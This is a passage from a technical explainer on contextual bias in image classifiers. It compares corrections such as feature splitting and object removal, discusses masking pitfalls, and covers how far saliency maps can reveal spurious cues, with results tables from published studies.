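Here $c$ is the chosen companion, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps cell by cell. If the ski map and the person map are both bright on the skier, the product is large and training reduces their overlap.

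The penalty alone would also allow both maps to drift away from their objects, so a second term keeps them close to the maps of an ordinary classifier trained beforehand:

$$L_R = \sum_{i \in I_b \cap I_c} \big|\text{CAM}_{\text{pre}}(i,b) - \text{CAM}(i,b)\big| + \big|\text{CAM}_{\text{pre}}(i,c) - \text{CAM}(i,c)\big|$$

The total loss is $\lambda_1 L_O + \lambda_2 L_R$ plus the usual binary cross-entropy. When Kim and colleagues used the published value of 0.01 for $\lambda_2$, their maps shrank to small spots far from the objects, and they had to raise the value to 0.1.

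The other method, feature splitting, leaves the maps alone and divides the 2,048 pooled features into two halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$, each with its own weights:

$$z = W_o^{\top} x_o + W_s^{\top} x_s$$

When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces $x_s$ with its recent average and does not update $W_s$, so only $W_o$ learns from the image. Both halves learn from all other images, and the classifier always uses both at test time.

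Images of skis alone also get a larger weight in the loss because they are rare. The weight is the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it, with a minimum of 3. For skis, this is $\sqrt{2180/29}$, or about 8.7.

The table gives the mean average precision, in percent, for the twenty biased classes. "Alone" means that the images show the class without its companion.

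| Training | Alone, original | Alone, repeated | With companion, original | With companion, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| overlap penalty | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| tenfold weight for images without companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |

Both studies found that the two methods help with objects that appear alone. When the companion is present, feature splitting barely lowers the score, whereas simply giving the rare images ten times the weight lowers it by more than five points. On the 60 object classes outside the biased group, the original scores for both methods fell only from 75.4 to 75.2.

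The gap between 24.5 and 66.2 exaggerates the bias, though, because average precision depends on how many images contain the class. According to Kim and colleagues, the test set has 984 images of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Each score comes from ranking one of the two ski groups against the same 39,511 images. If an unbiased classifier scored 90 images without skis higher than every image with skis, its average precision would be about 77% for the 984 images and only 5% for the nine.

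Three classes also account for about three quarters of the total improvement. With feature splitting, the score for objects alone rose from 2.8 to 27.0 for skis, from 12.3 to 34.0 for baseball gloves and from 14.8 to 34.4 for skateboards, but the test set has only 9, 9 and 24 images of them without a person. The scores of seven classes fell. Kim and colleagues looked for skateboards without people that only the new classifier recognised and found one, compared with eleven that both classifiers missed.

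They confirmed that the maps from $W_o$ tend to focus on the object and those from $W_s$ on its surroundings. However, the full maps of the different classifiers looked much alike, even for images that one classifier recognised and another did not. Feature splitting needed the extra weight for rare images. Without that weight, the score for objects alone was 23.6, slightly below ordinary training. Using the weight without the splitting gave 24.0.

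Results on other data were mixed. On DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, the share of correct attributes among the top three guesses rose from 7.0% to 12.2% for attributes that appeared without their usual companion. On Animals with Attributes, performance rose by 1.4 points in the original study but fell by 0.3 points in the replication.

### Missed objects and imagined ones

The bias score uses only images that contain the object. It can therefore show that a classifier misses skis when there is no skier, but not that it falsely detects skis when a skier appears without them.

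Take two classifiers that both give "skis" an average of 90% when skis appear with a person and 40% when they appear alone. Both have a bias score of 2.25. On images of people without skis, one could give "skis" 2% and the other 60%, and the score would be the same. Only the second would produce many false positives, and for maps of absent classes that is the important difference. (Average precision does count imagined skis to some extent, because images without skis can rank above images with them, but it mixes the two kinds of error.)

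Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measure the two errors separately. They call the class to detect "Main" and the companion "Spurious", and they sort the images into four groups according to which of them appear: Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. From the accuracy in each group they calculate two gaps:

$$\text{recall gap} = \text{acc}(\text{Both}) - \text{acc}(\text{Just Main})$$

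$$\text{hallucination gap} = \text{acc}(\text{Neither}) - \text{acc}(\text{Just Spurious})$$

A ResNet-18 trained on COCO finds 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person is present and 41.2% when nobody is, a recall gap of 45.4 points. The hallucination gap is only 0.5 points, since the classifier is right on 99.5% of images that show a person without a racket.

It would be easy to dismiss half a point, but Plumb and colleagues report that roughly 40% of the classifier's errors on "tennis racket" come from these images. Their rounded figures for COCO explain why. About 3% of images contain a racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of the images with rackets also contain a person. For 10,000 images, this gives approximately:

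| Group | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| racket and person | 297 | 86.6% | 40 missed rackets |
| racket only | 3 | 41.2% | 2 missed rackets |
| person only | 5,103 | 99.5% | 26 imagined rackets |
| neither | 4,597 | about 100% | none |

Of the 68 errors, 26 (38%) are false detections of rackets, all in images with people. The low accuracy on rackets without people causes only two errors because such images are rare. That accuracy estimate is also the least certain, since Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images to bring every group to at least 30, and with about 30 images the standard error would be around nine percentage points.

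The same counts suggest why the two gaps differ so much. In COCO, 5.5% of images with a person contain a racket, compared with 3% of all images. A person's presence should therefore raise the probability of a racket only slightly, while a person's absence should lower it to less than 0.1%. A classifier that relied on people exactly as much as these frequencies justify would often miss a racket shown without a person, but would rarely predict one that isn't there.

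About 23% of the images with a dining table contain a fork, compared with 0.8% of those without a table. A table is therefore much stronger evidence for a fork than a person is for a racket, so the classifier probably has a greater risk of falsely detecting forks than rackets.

The hallucination gap doesn't prove that the companion caused the error. Images of people without a labelled racket include some with baseball bats, which may resemble rackets, and perhaps some with rackets that the annotators missed. To check for a direct effect, Plumb and colleagues covered the people in images that showed both a person and a racket. The prediction for "tennis racket" changed in 63% of cases.

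They repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of classes and found 29 in which hiding the companion changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. The average across all pairs was 10%, so the grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the strongest effects. Counting how often two objects appear together would not have identified all 29. Predictions of "toothbrush" depended on people, even though people are no more common in images of toothbrushes than in other images, and predictions of "tie" depended on the absence of cats. In separate experiments with artificially strong correlations, 5 of 13 pairs showed little sign of the expected dependence.

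Their remedy is to retrain the last layer with edited images. For rackets, they make equal numbers of copies with the racket covered and with the person covered, so that a grey box doesn't indicate whether a racket is present. Across the 29 pairs, a version of the hallucination gap averaged over different cut-offs shrank by 28.1% of its original size. With Singh and colleagues' feature splitting, the same measure grew by 25.7% on average, although it shrank by 6.9% for the median pair. A method that helps a classifier recognise skis without a person can therefore leave it more likely to predict skis when a person has none.

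### Taking the object out of the picture

Covering the person in an image shows whether the classifier's racket score depends on people. For saliency maps of absent classes, it is more useful to remove the racket, leave the person, and measure the racket score again.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, did this for a multi-label classifier based on VGG-19 and the 80 COCO classes. They used the outlines in the dataset to cut out an object, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible background. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because larger holes were too hard to fill.

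From a photograph of a keyboard and a monitor, they made one version without the keyboard and another without the monitor. A classifier that recognises keyboards should give "keyboard" a higher score on the version that still has one. In general, for an image $I$ and a class $c_i$ in it, they require

$$S_{c_i}(I - c_j) \ \geq\ S_{c_i}(I - c_i) \qquad \text{for every other object } c_j \text{ in } I$$

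where $S_{c_i}$ is the score of the class and $I - c_j$ is the image without $c_j$.

The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. In one photograph, "keyboard" scored 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the monitor removed. If these scores are logits, as their size suggests, the classifier gave "keyboard" a probability of 99% when the keyboard was missing and 88% when it was visible. In another photograph, "person" scored higher with the person removed than with the kite removed.

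For computer mice, the rule failed in more than 90% of cases, although the classifier had an average precision of 0.88 for that class. Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because mice usually appear with other computer equipment in those images too.

A case counts toward the 34% if removing even one companion lowers the score below that of the image without the object. Both scores may be far below the cut-off, so the 34% is not a false positive rate. When the scores from removing each companion in turn were averaged, the image without the object scored higher than that average in 24% of cases. The filled-in area may also affect the score.

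Shetty and colleagues then trained a classifier with the edited images and an added penalty for breaking the rule:

$$L_h = \sum_{c_i \in I} \max\Big[0,\ S_{c_i}(I - c_i) - \min_{j \neq i} S_{c_i}(I - c_j)\Big]$$

For the keyboard photograph, that term would be 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68. The violation rate fell from 34% to 25% overall and from 95% to 36% for mice, while mean average precision on ordinary images stayed at 0.60. Much of the dependence on companions was therefore unnecessary for accuracy on COCO.

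Plumb and colleagues show why one shouldn't rely on a saliency map of the original image instead. In one of their photographs, the map for "tennis racket" makes the person seem irrelevant. But the classifier misses the racket when the person is removed, and it still predicts a racket when the racket is removed. Their map uses plain gradients, which describe the effects of tiny changes, and removing a whole person is a much larger change.

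Searching for real photographs of the companion alone avoids the need for edited images. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class whose object is absent. Their example is a bird feeder that makes the classifier predict "hummingbird".

To find such features, they split the logit of class $k$ into contributions from patterns that vary among its training images:

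$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For "hummingbird", one of these patterns corresponds to feeders, which are fully visible in about 15% of the training images. A person checked the ten most promising patterns for each ImageNet class and kept those that mainly showed something other than the object and whose Grad-CAM maps lay mostly off it. This took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 patterns in 233 of the 1,000 classes remained.

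Neuhaus and colleagues then collected web photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. These are selected examples, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is. Unlike a multi-label classifier, these classifiers had to choose one class for each picture, and many of the pictures contained no ImageNet object.

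The same calculation provides a correction that needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive contributions of the patterns $\mathcal{S}_k$ that the human checkers marked:

$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\big\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big\}$$

A hummingbird at a feeder then gets a high score only if the rest of the evidence is strong enough. The method could in principle also show how much of a "bottle" logit comes from tables, because a multi-label classifier with a linear final layer has logits of the same form.

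### Vision-language models and other recent tests

Removal tests on ImageNet suggest that dependence on context varies greatly between classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) fills in the area of the labelled object and checks whether classifiers still give the original label. They often do for snorkels, bobsleds, gondolas, volleyballs and canoes, but seldom for box turtles or for dog breeds such as Chihuahuas and Maltese dogs.

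The result for dogs may partly reflect the class list, which separates dogs by breed. A living room can be evidence of a dog, but hardly of a particular breed. The room could influence the prediction more in a classifier with a single dog class, such as one trained on VOC-2007.

Vision-language models that answer questions about images can make the same mistake. *SpurLens* (2025) tests three of them on classes from Hard ImageNet, a set of ImageNet classes whose objects often appear in typical surroundings. One can remove an object from these models' input by leaving out the image patches that cover it.

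For each class, the method searches for the cue with the largest "HR gap". This appears to be the difference between how often a model wrongly reports the missing object when the cue is in the image and when it isn't. The table gives each class's cue and its gap in percentage points.

| Missing object | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skis | goggles, 56.7 | goggles, 62.7 | slope, 66.0 |
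| balance beam | tumbling mats, 28.0 | playground, 38.0 | tumbling mats, 52.0 |
| dog sled | collar, 38.0 | collar, 32.7 | collar, 44.7 |
| sunglasses | cap, 10.7 | cap, 17.3 | cap, 17.3 |
| howler monkey | fallen logs, 8.7 | banana, 2.7 | fallen leaves, 9.3 |

Recognition of skis again depends strongly on their surroundings, as it did in Singh and colleagues' much older classifiers. Goggles, slopes and tumbling mats look nothing like the missing objects, so resemblance probably doesn't explain the dependence. The reported gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the method reports only the largest gap it finds for each class, using 50 images at a time. Models released since then may do better, but much larger training sets had clearly not removed the dependence from these three.

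### When context helps

Context is often useful evidence, especially when an object is small, blurred or half hidden. Suppose an image contains a thin metal shape that multiplies the odds of a fork by ten. The shape may or may not be on a dining table. Given the frequencies in COCO, and assuming that the shape and the table are independent pieces of evidence, the probability of a fork is about 75% with a table, 8% without one, and 24% if the surroundings are unknown. A classifier that ignored the table would miss many real forks.

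Shetty and colleagues give a similar example from a model that outlines objects. Removing a plant changed the outline of its pot in half of the images, often because the model then labelled the pot as a rubbish bin. They consider this dependence reasonable, since an empty pot looks like a bin. They object more to a model that relies on cars to distinguish a road from a pavement.

Discouraging a classifier from using context can lower its scores. In Singh and colleagues' results on COCO-Stuff, the overlap penalty lowered the score for spoons near a bowl from 42.7 to 35.9 and the score for cups on a dining table from 68.1 to 63.0. They suggest that the area around the companion contains useful information, which the penalty discourages the classifier from using. Feature splitting left the score for spoons almost unchanged at 42.6 and raised the score for cups to 70.2.

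But feature splitting made cups harder to recognise without a table, lowering the score from 33.0 to 27.4. Kim and colleagues found a similar drop, from 29.5 to 23.2. For this pair, the method seems to have increased the dependence on context that it was meant to reduce. Cups appear without a dining table in about half their training images, so they needed much less correction than skis.

A more drastic approach is to remove every training image that shows a biased class with its companion. In the original study, this reduced the score for objects with their companions from 66.2 to 28.7. In the repeated study, the score fell only from 65.0 to 59.6. The loss can't be entirely due to context, because this approach also discards more than a third of the training images.

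Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on the images the classifier will handle. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, and hiding the aeroplanes changed its prediction for half of the runway images. Their correction lowered the average precision on ordinary images from 95.0 to 92.8, but raised it from 48.9 to 83.2 on a balanced set, where aeroplanes were equally common in both kinds of scene. They add that a correction may not be worthwhile if the mix of images is certain to stay the same.

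Reasonable use of context can also produce a bright map for an absent class. If a classifier detects a dining table but can't identify what is on it, a probability of about 23% for "fork" would match the frequencies in COCO, and the fork map could rightly highlight the table. If the table is clearly empty, the probability should be much lower. A classifier that still gives "fork" 60% is relying too heavily on the table.

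## Telling a single error from a learned bias

If a classifier predicts a fork on an empty dining table, it may have made a one-off mistake, or it may raise the fork score for tables in general. A failure case is a single false positive on a single picture. A learned bias is a dependence that recurs across pictures. The cue behind a bias can be a usual companion of the object, such as a table, or a lookalike, such as a vase that resembles a bottle. One can write the strength of a bias as the average change that a cue $q$ makes to the logit of class $c$:

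$$\Delta_c(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_c(x_{+q}) - z_c(x_{-q})\big]$$

Here $x_{+q}$ and $x_{-q}$ are versions of the same picture with and without the cue, and neither contains an object of class $c$.

A failure case can be a symptom of a bias, but a bias often changes no prediction. Suppose a table adds 1.5 to the bottle logit. In a picture where the logit would otherwise be −3, the table raises the probability from 5% to 18%. This is still below a 50% cut-off, so the prediction doesn't change and the bias goes unnoticed. In a picture where a glass has already raised the logit to −1, the table raises the probability from 27% to 62%, and the classifier predicts a bottle. Other failure cases come from a chance arrangement of shapes that rarely recurs, so there is no bias to correct.

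### Six tests

Six tests, in the order below, can separate these explanations. The first is to look for the object in the picture. If a bottle is there, the picture is not a failure case. The second is to check the classifier's probability on the full picture. If it is below the cut-off, there is no false positive to explain, and the bright region may come from rescaling the map, although a bias is still possible.

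The third test is to draw the map for a class picked at random. If that map marks the same region as the bottle map, the classifier may still be wrong about the bottle, but finding out why requires a different saliency method.

If the map depends on the class, one can hide the highlighted region and run the classifier again. Logits are better to compare than probabilities, because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. A fall from 99% to 95% lowers the logit by 1.65, while a fall from 60% to 30% lowers it by only 1.25. If the logit drops sharply, the region probably contributed to the score. If it hardly changes, the map may mark the wrong place, or the rest of the picture may be enough for the classifier, as when one of two glasses on a table is hidden and the other is still visible.

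Hiding any part of a picture can change the score, so the fifth test compares hiding the highlighted region with hiding areas of the same size and shape elsewhere, preferably in several positions. Suppose the bottle logit is 0.42 (a probability of 60%). If hiding the highlighted region lowers it to −2.0 (12%), while hiding other areas lowers it to 0.2 on average (55%), the highlighted region matters more than the others. If the logit fell to −2.0 wherever the hidden area was, we would learn nothing about this region from the drop. The logit can also rise if the hidden area counted against a bottle.

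The tests so far use one picture, so even a clear result doesn't show whether the error recurs. The last test compares many pictures without bottles, some with the suspected cue and some without it. Plumb and colleagues call these groups "Just Spurious" and "Neither". If the bottle logits are about the same in both groups, one can rule out a large bias towards that cue. If they are higher with the cue, the cause may still be something that accompanies it, such as the glasses on a table, so one should also add or remove the cue in the same picture.

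Counting false positives is a weak way to make this comparison. For example, the classifier might find a false bottle in 6 of 200 pictures with a table and in 2 of 200 without one. If tables made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise in more than a quarter of such comparisons. Comparing average logits uses all 400 pictures and also detects a bias too small to push the logit past the cut-off.

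### What the tests show for the bottle photograph

The published evidence covers the first two tests and most of the third for the photograph in the supplement to *What You See is What You Classify*.

| Test | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| look for the object | no bottle, according to Stalder and colleagues |
| read the probability | 60.38% |
| compare with a random class | all other absent classes have much weaker masks |
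| hide the highlighted region | none |
| hide an equal area elsewhere | none |
| compare many pictures with and without the cue | none |

The supplement has no mask for a randomly chosen class, but its list of the five strongest masks is almost as good for comparison. After "bottle", the absent class with the strongest mask is "bird", whose average activation of 2.10 is about a fifth of the bottle's 9.87. So the Explainer doesn't produce a strong mask for every class in this image. The bottle mask could still lie on the same pixels as the person mask. Stalder and colleagues mention such overlaps in two of the ResNet-50 pictures, including the one with the television, and call them rare, but they don't list the bottle photograph among them.

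The photograph is therefore a failure case, and nobody has published a test of whether it is also part of a bias. Stalder and colleagues conclude from their examples that the masks mark either the correct object or regions that reflect "ambiguous biases in the classifier itself", but a single photograph can't establish a bias. Their remark that the Explainer helps to detect biases quickly has the same problem, because they base it on the highlighted train tracks and didn't test the classifier on tracks without trains.

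The missing tests would take little work. For the last one, VOC-2007 has roughly 5,000 test pictures already labelled for people and dining tables. Comparing the bottle logit across bottle-free pictures that contain a person, a table, both or neither would show whether this combination regularly raises the logit. If the mask lies on some other object, such as a glass, someone would first have to find pictures that contain one.

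### How hiding a region can mislead

Hiding a region is useful only if the hidden part stops contributing to the score, but the classifier still receives a black shape in its place. Although a completely black picture gets relatively high scores for all classes, Stalder and colleagues also report that masked pictures have lower logits overall, and they adjust the cut-offs accordingly. Masking can evidently raise or lower scores, and a cut-off chosen for ordinary pictures may not suit masked ones.

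The supplement also reports accuracy after masking the VOC-2007 test pictures to keep only what the Explainer marks. With adjusted cut-offs, precision, the share of predicted classes that are correct, fell from 88.4% to 86.4% for VGG-16 and from 85.2% to 77.3% for ResNet-50. Recall, the share of labelled classes that the classifier finds, fell slightly for both.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate three effects of hiding part of a picture: the loss of its content, the new colour, and the shape of the hidden area. They hid increasingly large parts of ImageNet pictures from a ResNet-50 and plotted its accuracy against the share hidden. The table gives the area under this curve, so a higher number means the classifier stayed more accurate as more of the picture was hidden. They tested hiding squares of 16 by 16 pixels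 and, separately, connected segments of similar colour.

| Method | Squares, random order | Squares, most important first | Segments, random order | Segments, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.395 | 0.124 |
| grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.463 | 0.137 |
| layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.551 | 0.159 |

Hiding random parts of the picture with black or grey squares did more damage than hiding the most important parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, which are both ImageNet classes. Someone who used random squares as the control for a highlighted region could wrongly conclude that the region was unimportant, when the pattern of squares had caused the extra damage. With connected segments, all three methods give the expected order. The control area should therefore have the same shape as the highlighted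 region.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. A pair of sunglasses blacked out along their outline still looks like sunglasses. The mask's colour can suggest a class too. With black masking, the classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. In the bottle photograph, blacking out a vase along its outline could leave a shape that looks even more like a bottle. The bottle score would then stay high, and the vase would wrongly seem irrelevant.

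To measure the effect of shape, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask hides the same area, but its outline no longer resembles the object and parts of the object are uncovered, so accuracy should rise. If the rise is small, the intact outline probably helped the classifier. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, the rise was much smaller with masks filled with black or grey than with layer masking, their own method. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with the object fully hidden than with the broken mask.

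Layer masking keeps the hidden area out of the calculation at every layer. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip just inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, because a sudden jump to zero would activate the filters that detect edges. After the convolution, it updates the mask, counting an output cell as visible if at least one of its inputs was. At the final average pooling, it divides by the visible share:

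$$h_m(f, m) = \frac{\text{mean}(f \odot m)}{\text{mean}(m)}$$

where $f$ is a feature map and $m$ is the mask at that layer. If half of a feature map is visible and has a mean of 4, ordinary pooling over the whole map, with zeros in the hidden half, gives 2. Layer masking gives 4.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% with up to half of the picture hidden in random squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi also used layer masking to hide segments in LIME. They then covered LIME's 20 highest-ranked segments and measured the accuracy, where a larger drop means a better explanation. With square segments, the accuracy was 61% when LIME had used grey masking and 33% when it had used layer masking. The explanations made with layer masking also matched the objects' outlines more closely.

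The method suits networks that end in average pooling. VGG-16 passes its last grid of features to fully connected layers, so the hidden cells would probably enter those layers as zeros, another unusual input. For the bottle photograph, comparing several kinds of filling would be safer, because none is neutral. A blurred copy keeps some of the hidden information, so a classifier that copes well with blur may keep its score even if it depends on the region. A generative model can fill the gap more naturally, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that it may redraw what it was supposed to remove, such as a dog's snout.

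Training the classifier on masked pictures only partly helps. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches, and it handled grey areas much better but still responded to the shape of some masks. Stalder and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on pictures masked by the Explainer to make it less dependent on backgrounds. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues train a network to mask its own feature maps for a similar purpose. But retraining produces a different classifier from the one that predicted the bottle.

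### Plausible maps for a class whose features hardly matter

Looking at a few maps is much easier than hiding regions in hundreds of pictures. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a bias to test whether maps alone would reveal it. They pasted a ball into every picture of a cat, without covering the cat, and left pictures of dogs unchanged. Then they trained two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, to tell cats from dogs. On test pictures without balls, accuracy dropped from 99% to 74% for EfficientNet and from 97% to 80% for MobileNet, so both had learned to use the ball.

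In networks trained without balls, about 70% to 90% of the total value of a map for cats lay on the cat, compared with 20% to 50% in the biased networks. The ball's share rose from at most 10% to between 30% and 80% in the biased networks, depending on the network and the saliency method. The maps for dogs had most of their value on the dog in both cases.

To check whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction, Schaaf and colleagues replaced the most strongly highlighted areas with random values, one small square at a time, and averaged the drop in the prediction score over 100 steps. The results below use maps made with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the picture fades in from black. The last column gives the results for squares chosen at random.

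| Network | Cat pictures | Dog pictures | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, biased | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, biased | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, unbiased | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, unbiased | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the biased EfficientNet, destroying the highlighted parts of a dog had no effect on the score. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network based its decisions almost entirely on the ball. A person who saw a map covering the dog would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the dog's features.

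The unbiased networks show a similar imbalance in the other direction, with hardly any drop for cats. Even without a ball, a network with only two classes can learn to recognise one and treat the other as the default. A low figure for dogs therefore does not prove a bias by itself. The problem may be smaller in a classifier with twenty VOC classes, because the absence of a ball would not distinguish a dog from a bus.

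A second experiment shows that a test that hides part of the image can also miss a bias. Schaaf and colleagues placed five kinds of fruit on various backgrounds, but always put apples in front of apple trees. On mixed backgrounds, the accuracy of both networks fell to 77%. But destroying the highlighted areas in the biased apple pictures lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.07, less than the 0.13 drop from destroying random squares. The tree background filled the picture, so enough of it always remained to support the score. If the score barely changes when a small region is hidden, the cue may be larger than that region. Schaaf and colleagues advise against judging a map by eye or by a single measure.

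### Evidence against a class that is not in the picture

If a network classifies every picture without a ball as a dog, the ball should appear as negative evidence in the "dog" map for a picture of a cat with a ball. *What is Missing?* uses such maps on photographs of skin lesions, which a network must classify as benign or malignant.

In the ISIC collection of such photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. The researchers created a stronger version of this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture and to no malignant ones. They used 1,168 training pictures, balanced between the two classes, and a version of ResNet-50 whose maps are practical to control during training.

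The usual correction penalises the map for "benign" wherever it lies on the patch. The researchers added the same penalty for the map of "malignant", the class that is not in the picture:

$$L = L_{\text{bce}} + \lambda\left(\frac{|A_{\text{benign}}\,P|}{|P|} + \frac{|A_{\text{malignant}}\,P|}{|P|}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the map for each class on a benign picture, $P$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the bars denote the total size of the values. A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. The usual correction has only the "benign" term, so they doubled its weight to make the comparison fair.

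The table shows the accuracy on 524 other pictures, averaged over five training runs. "Swapped" means the malignant pictures have patches and the benign ones do not.

| Correction | Patches as in training, average | No patches: benign | No patches: malignant | No patches: average | Swapped: malignant | Swapped: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
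| "benign" map only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| both maps | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Without a correction, the network relies almost entirely on the patch. The usual correction only partly fixes this. It raises accuracy on pictures without patches from 0.51 to 0.77, but adding a patch to the malignant lesions lowers their accuracy from 0.88 to 0.17. This drop can be explained by the map for "malignant", where the patch on a benign picture still has strong negative values. The network had learned to ignore the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used it as evidence against "malignant".

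Correcting both maps raises the average on pictures without patches to 0.81, the same as for a network that never saw a patch. The researchers conclude that this removes the bias, but their figures for swapped patches don't quite support that. The bias is weaker, but a patch still lowers the accuracy for malignant lesions from 0.88 to 0.43.

They repeated the experiment with the bias in only half of the training pictures. On pictures without patches, average accuracy was almost the same with no correction (0.82), the usual correction (0.83) and the full correction (0.83). With swapped patches, it was 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64. A test set without patches would therefore not have revealed the problem. In a vision transformer, including the "malignant" map raised accuracy with swapped patches only from 0.56 to 0.60.

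Negative values need checking like any other highlight. *What is Missing?* notes that they don't prove a cue lowers the score, because maps can be noisy. The researchers checked this by adding patches to malignant pictures. The average "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73, so the patches did lower the class's score. The total negative value in the maps rose from 927 to 1,469, so nearly two thirds of it was there before they added the patches. A dark area in a single map could easily be part of that background.

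The same check on ImageNet shows how easily evidence for another class can be mistaken for evidence against the predicted one. For each correctly classified picture, the researchers found the feature map that contributed most to the prediction and pasted in image fragments that strongly suppress it. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random fragments. But the fragments can also contain parts of other animals or objects, which raise the scores of other classes. When the researchers prevented any feature from becoming stronger, only 8.2% of the predictions changed, compared with 3.5% for random fragments. Negative evidence seems to matter, but it accounts for a small part of the original effect.

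### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Someone who receives a finished classifier usually doesn't know which cue to look for, whereas the researchers in the skin experiment knew where the patch was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help when the cue is unknown. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to an artificial cue: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

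To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they took pictures without it that the classifier did not assign to the linked class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many changed to $j$:

$$S_j(q) = P\big[\hat y(x_{+q}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x_{-q}) \neq j\big]$$

They called a classifier biased if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and cue. The same score would work for a multi-label classifier if it counted how often the class crossed its decision cut-off. This count would miss a weaker bias, so one would also have to record the change in the logit.

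Adebayo and colleagues then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images, and they treat values above 0.75 as high. For hand X-rays with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 with the biased classifier and 0.56 with the normal one. For dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the normal classifier's map was slightly closer to the ideal even though that classifier ignored the tag. Some of this similarity may come from empty areas the maps share. Even so, a bright tag in a gradient map was poor evidence that the classifier used the tag.

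The map has nothing to mark in pictures without the cue. For these pictures, the gradient maps of the biased and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the authors' scale. The bias therefore changed the maps, but a user normally has no unbiased classifier to compare with, and the differences don't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods had trouble even when it was present.

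For a visible cue, they advise using pictures that contain it and drawing the map for the class linked to it. To check whether tables raise the bottle score, one would draw bottle maps for pictures of tables, including those without a bottle. This only helps someone who already suspects tables. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to compare explanation methods when nobody has named the cue, and concludes more optimistically that some of them may be effective.

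Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Biased, no warning | Normal, warning | Biased, warning |
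|---|---|---|---|---|
| saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Participants who saw saliency maps gave the biased classifier a median rating one point lower than those who saw only predictions, but that rating was still in the middle of the scale. The warning did not change the ratings with saliency maps. The median rating of the biased classifier fell below 3 only among participants who had both the warning and the concept scores.
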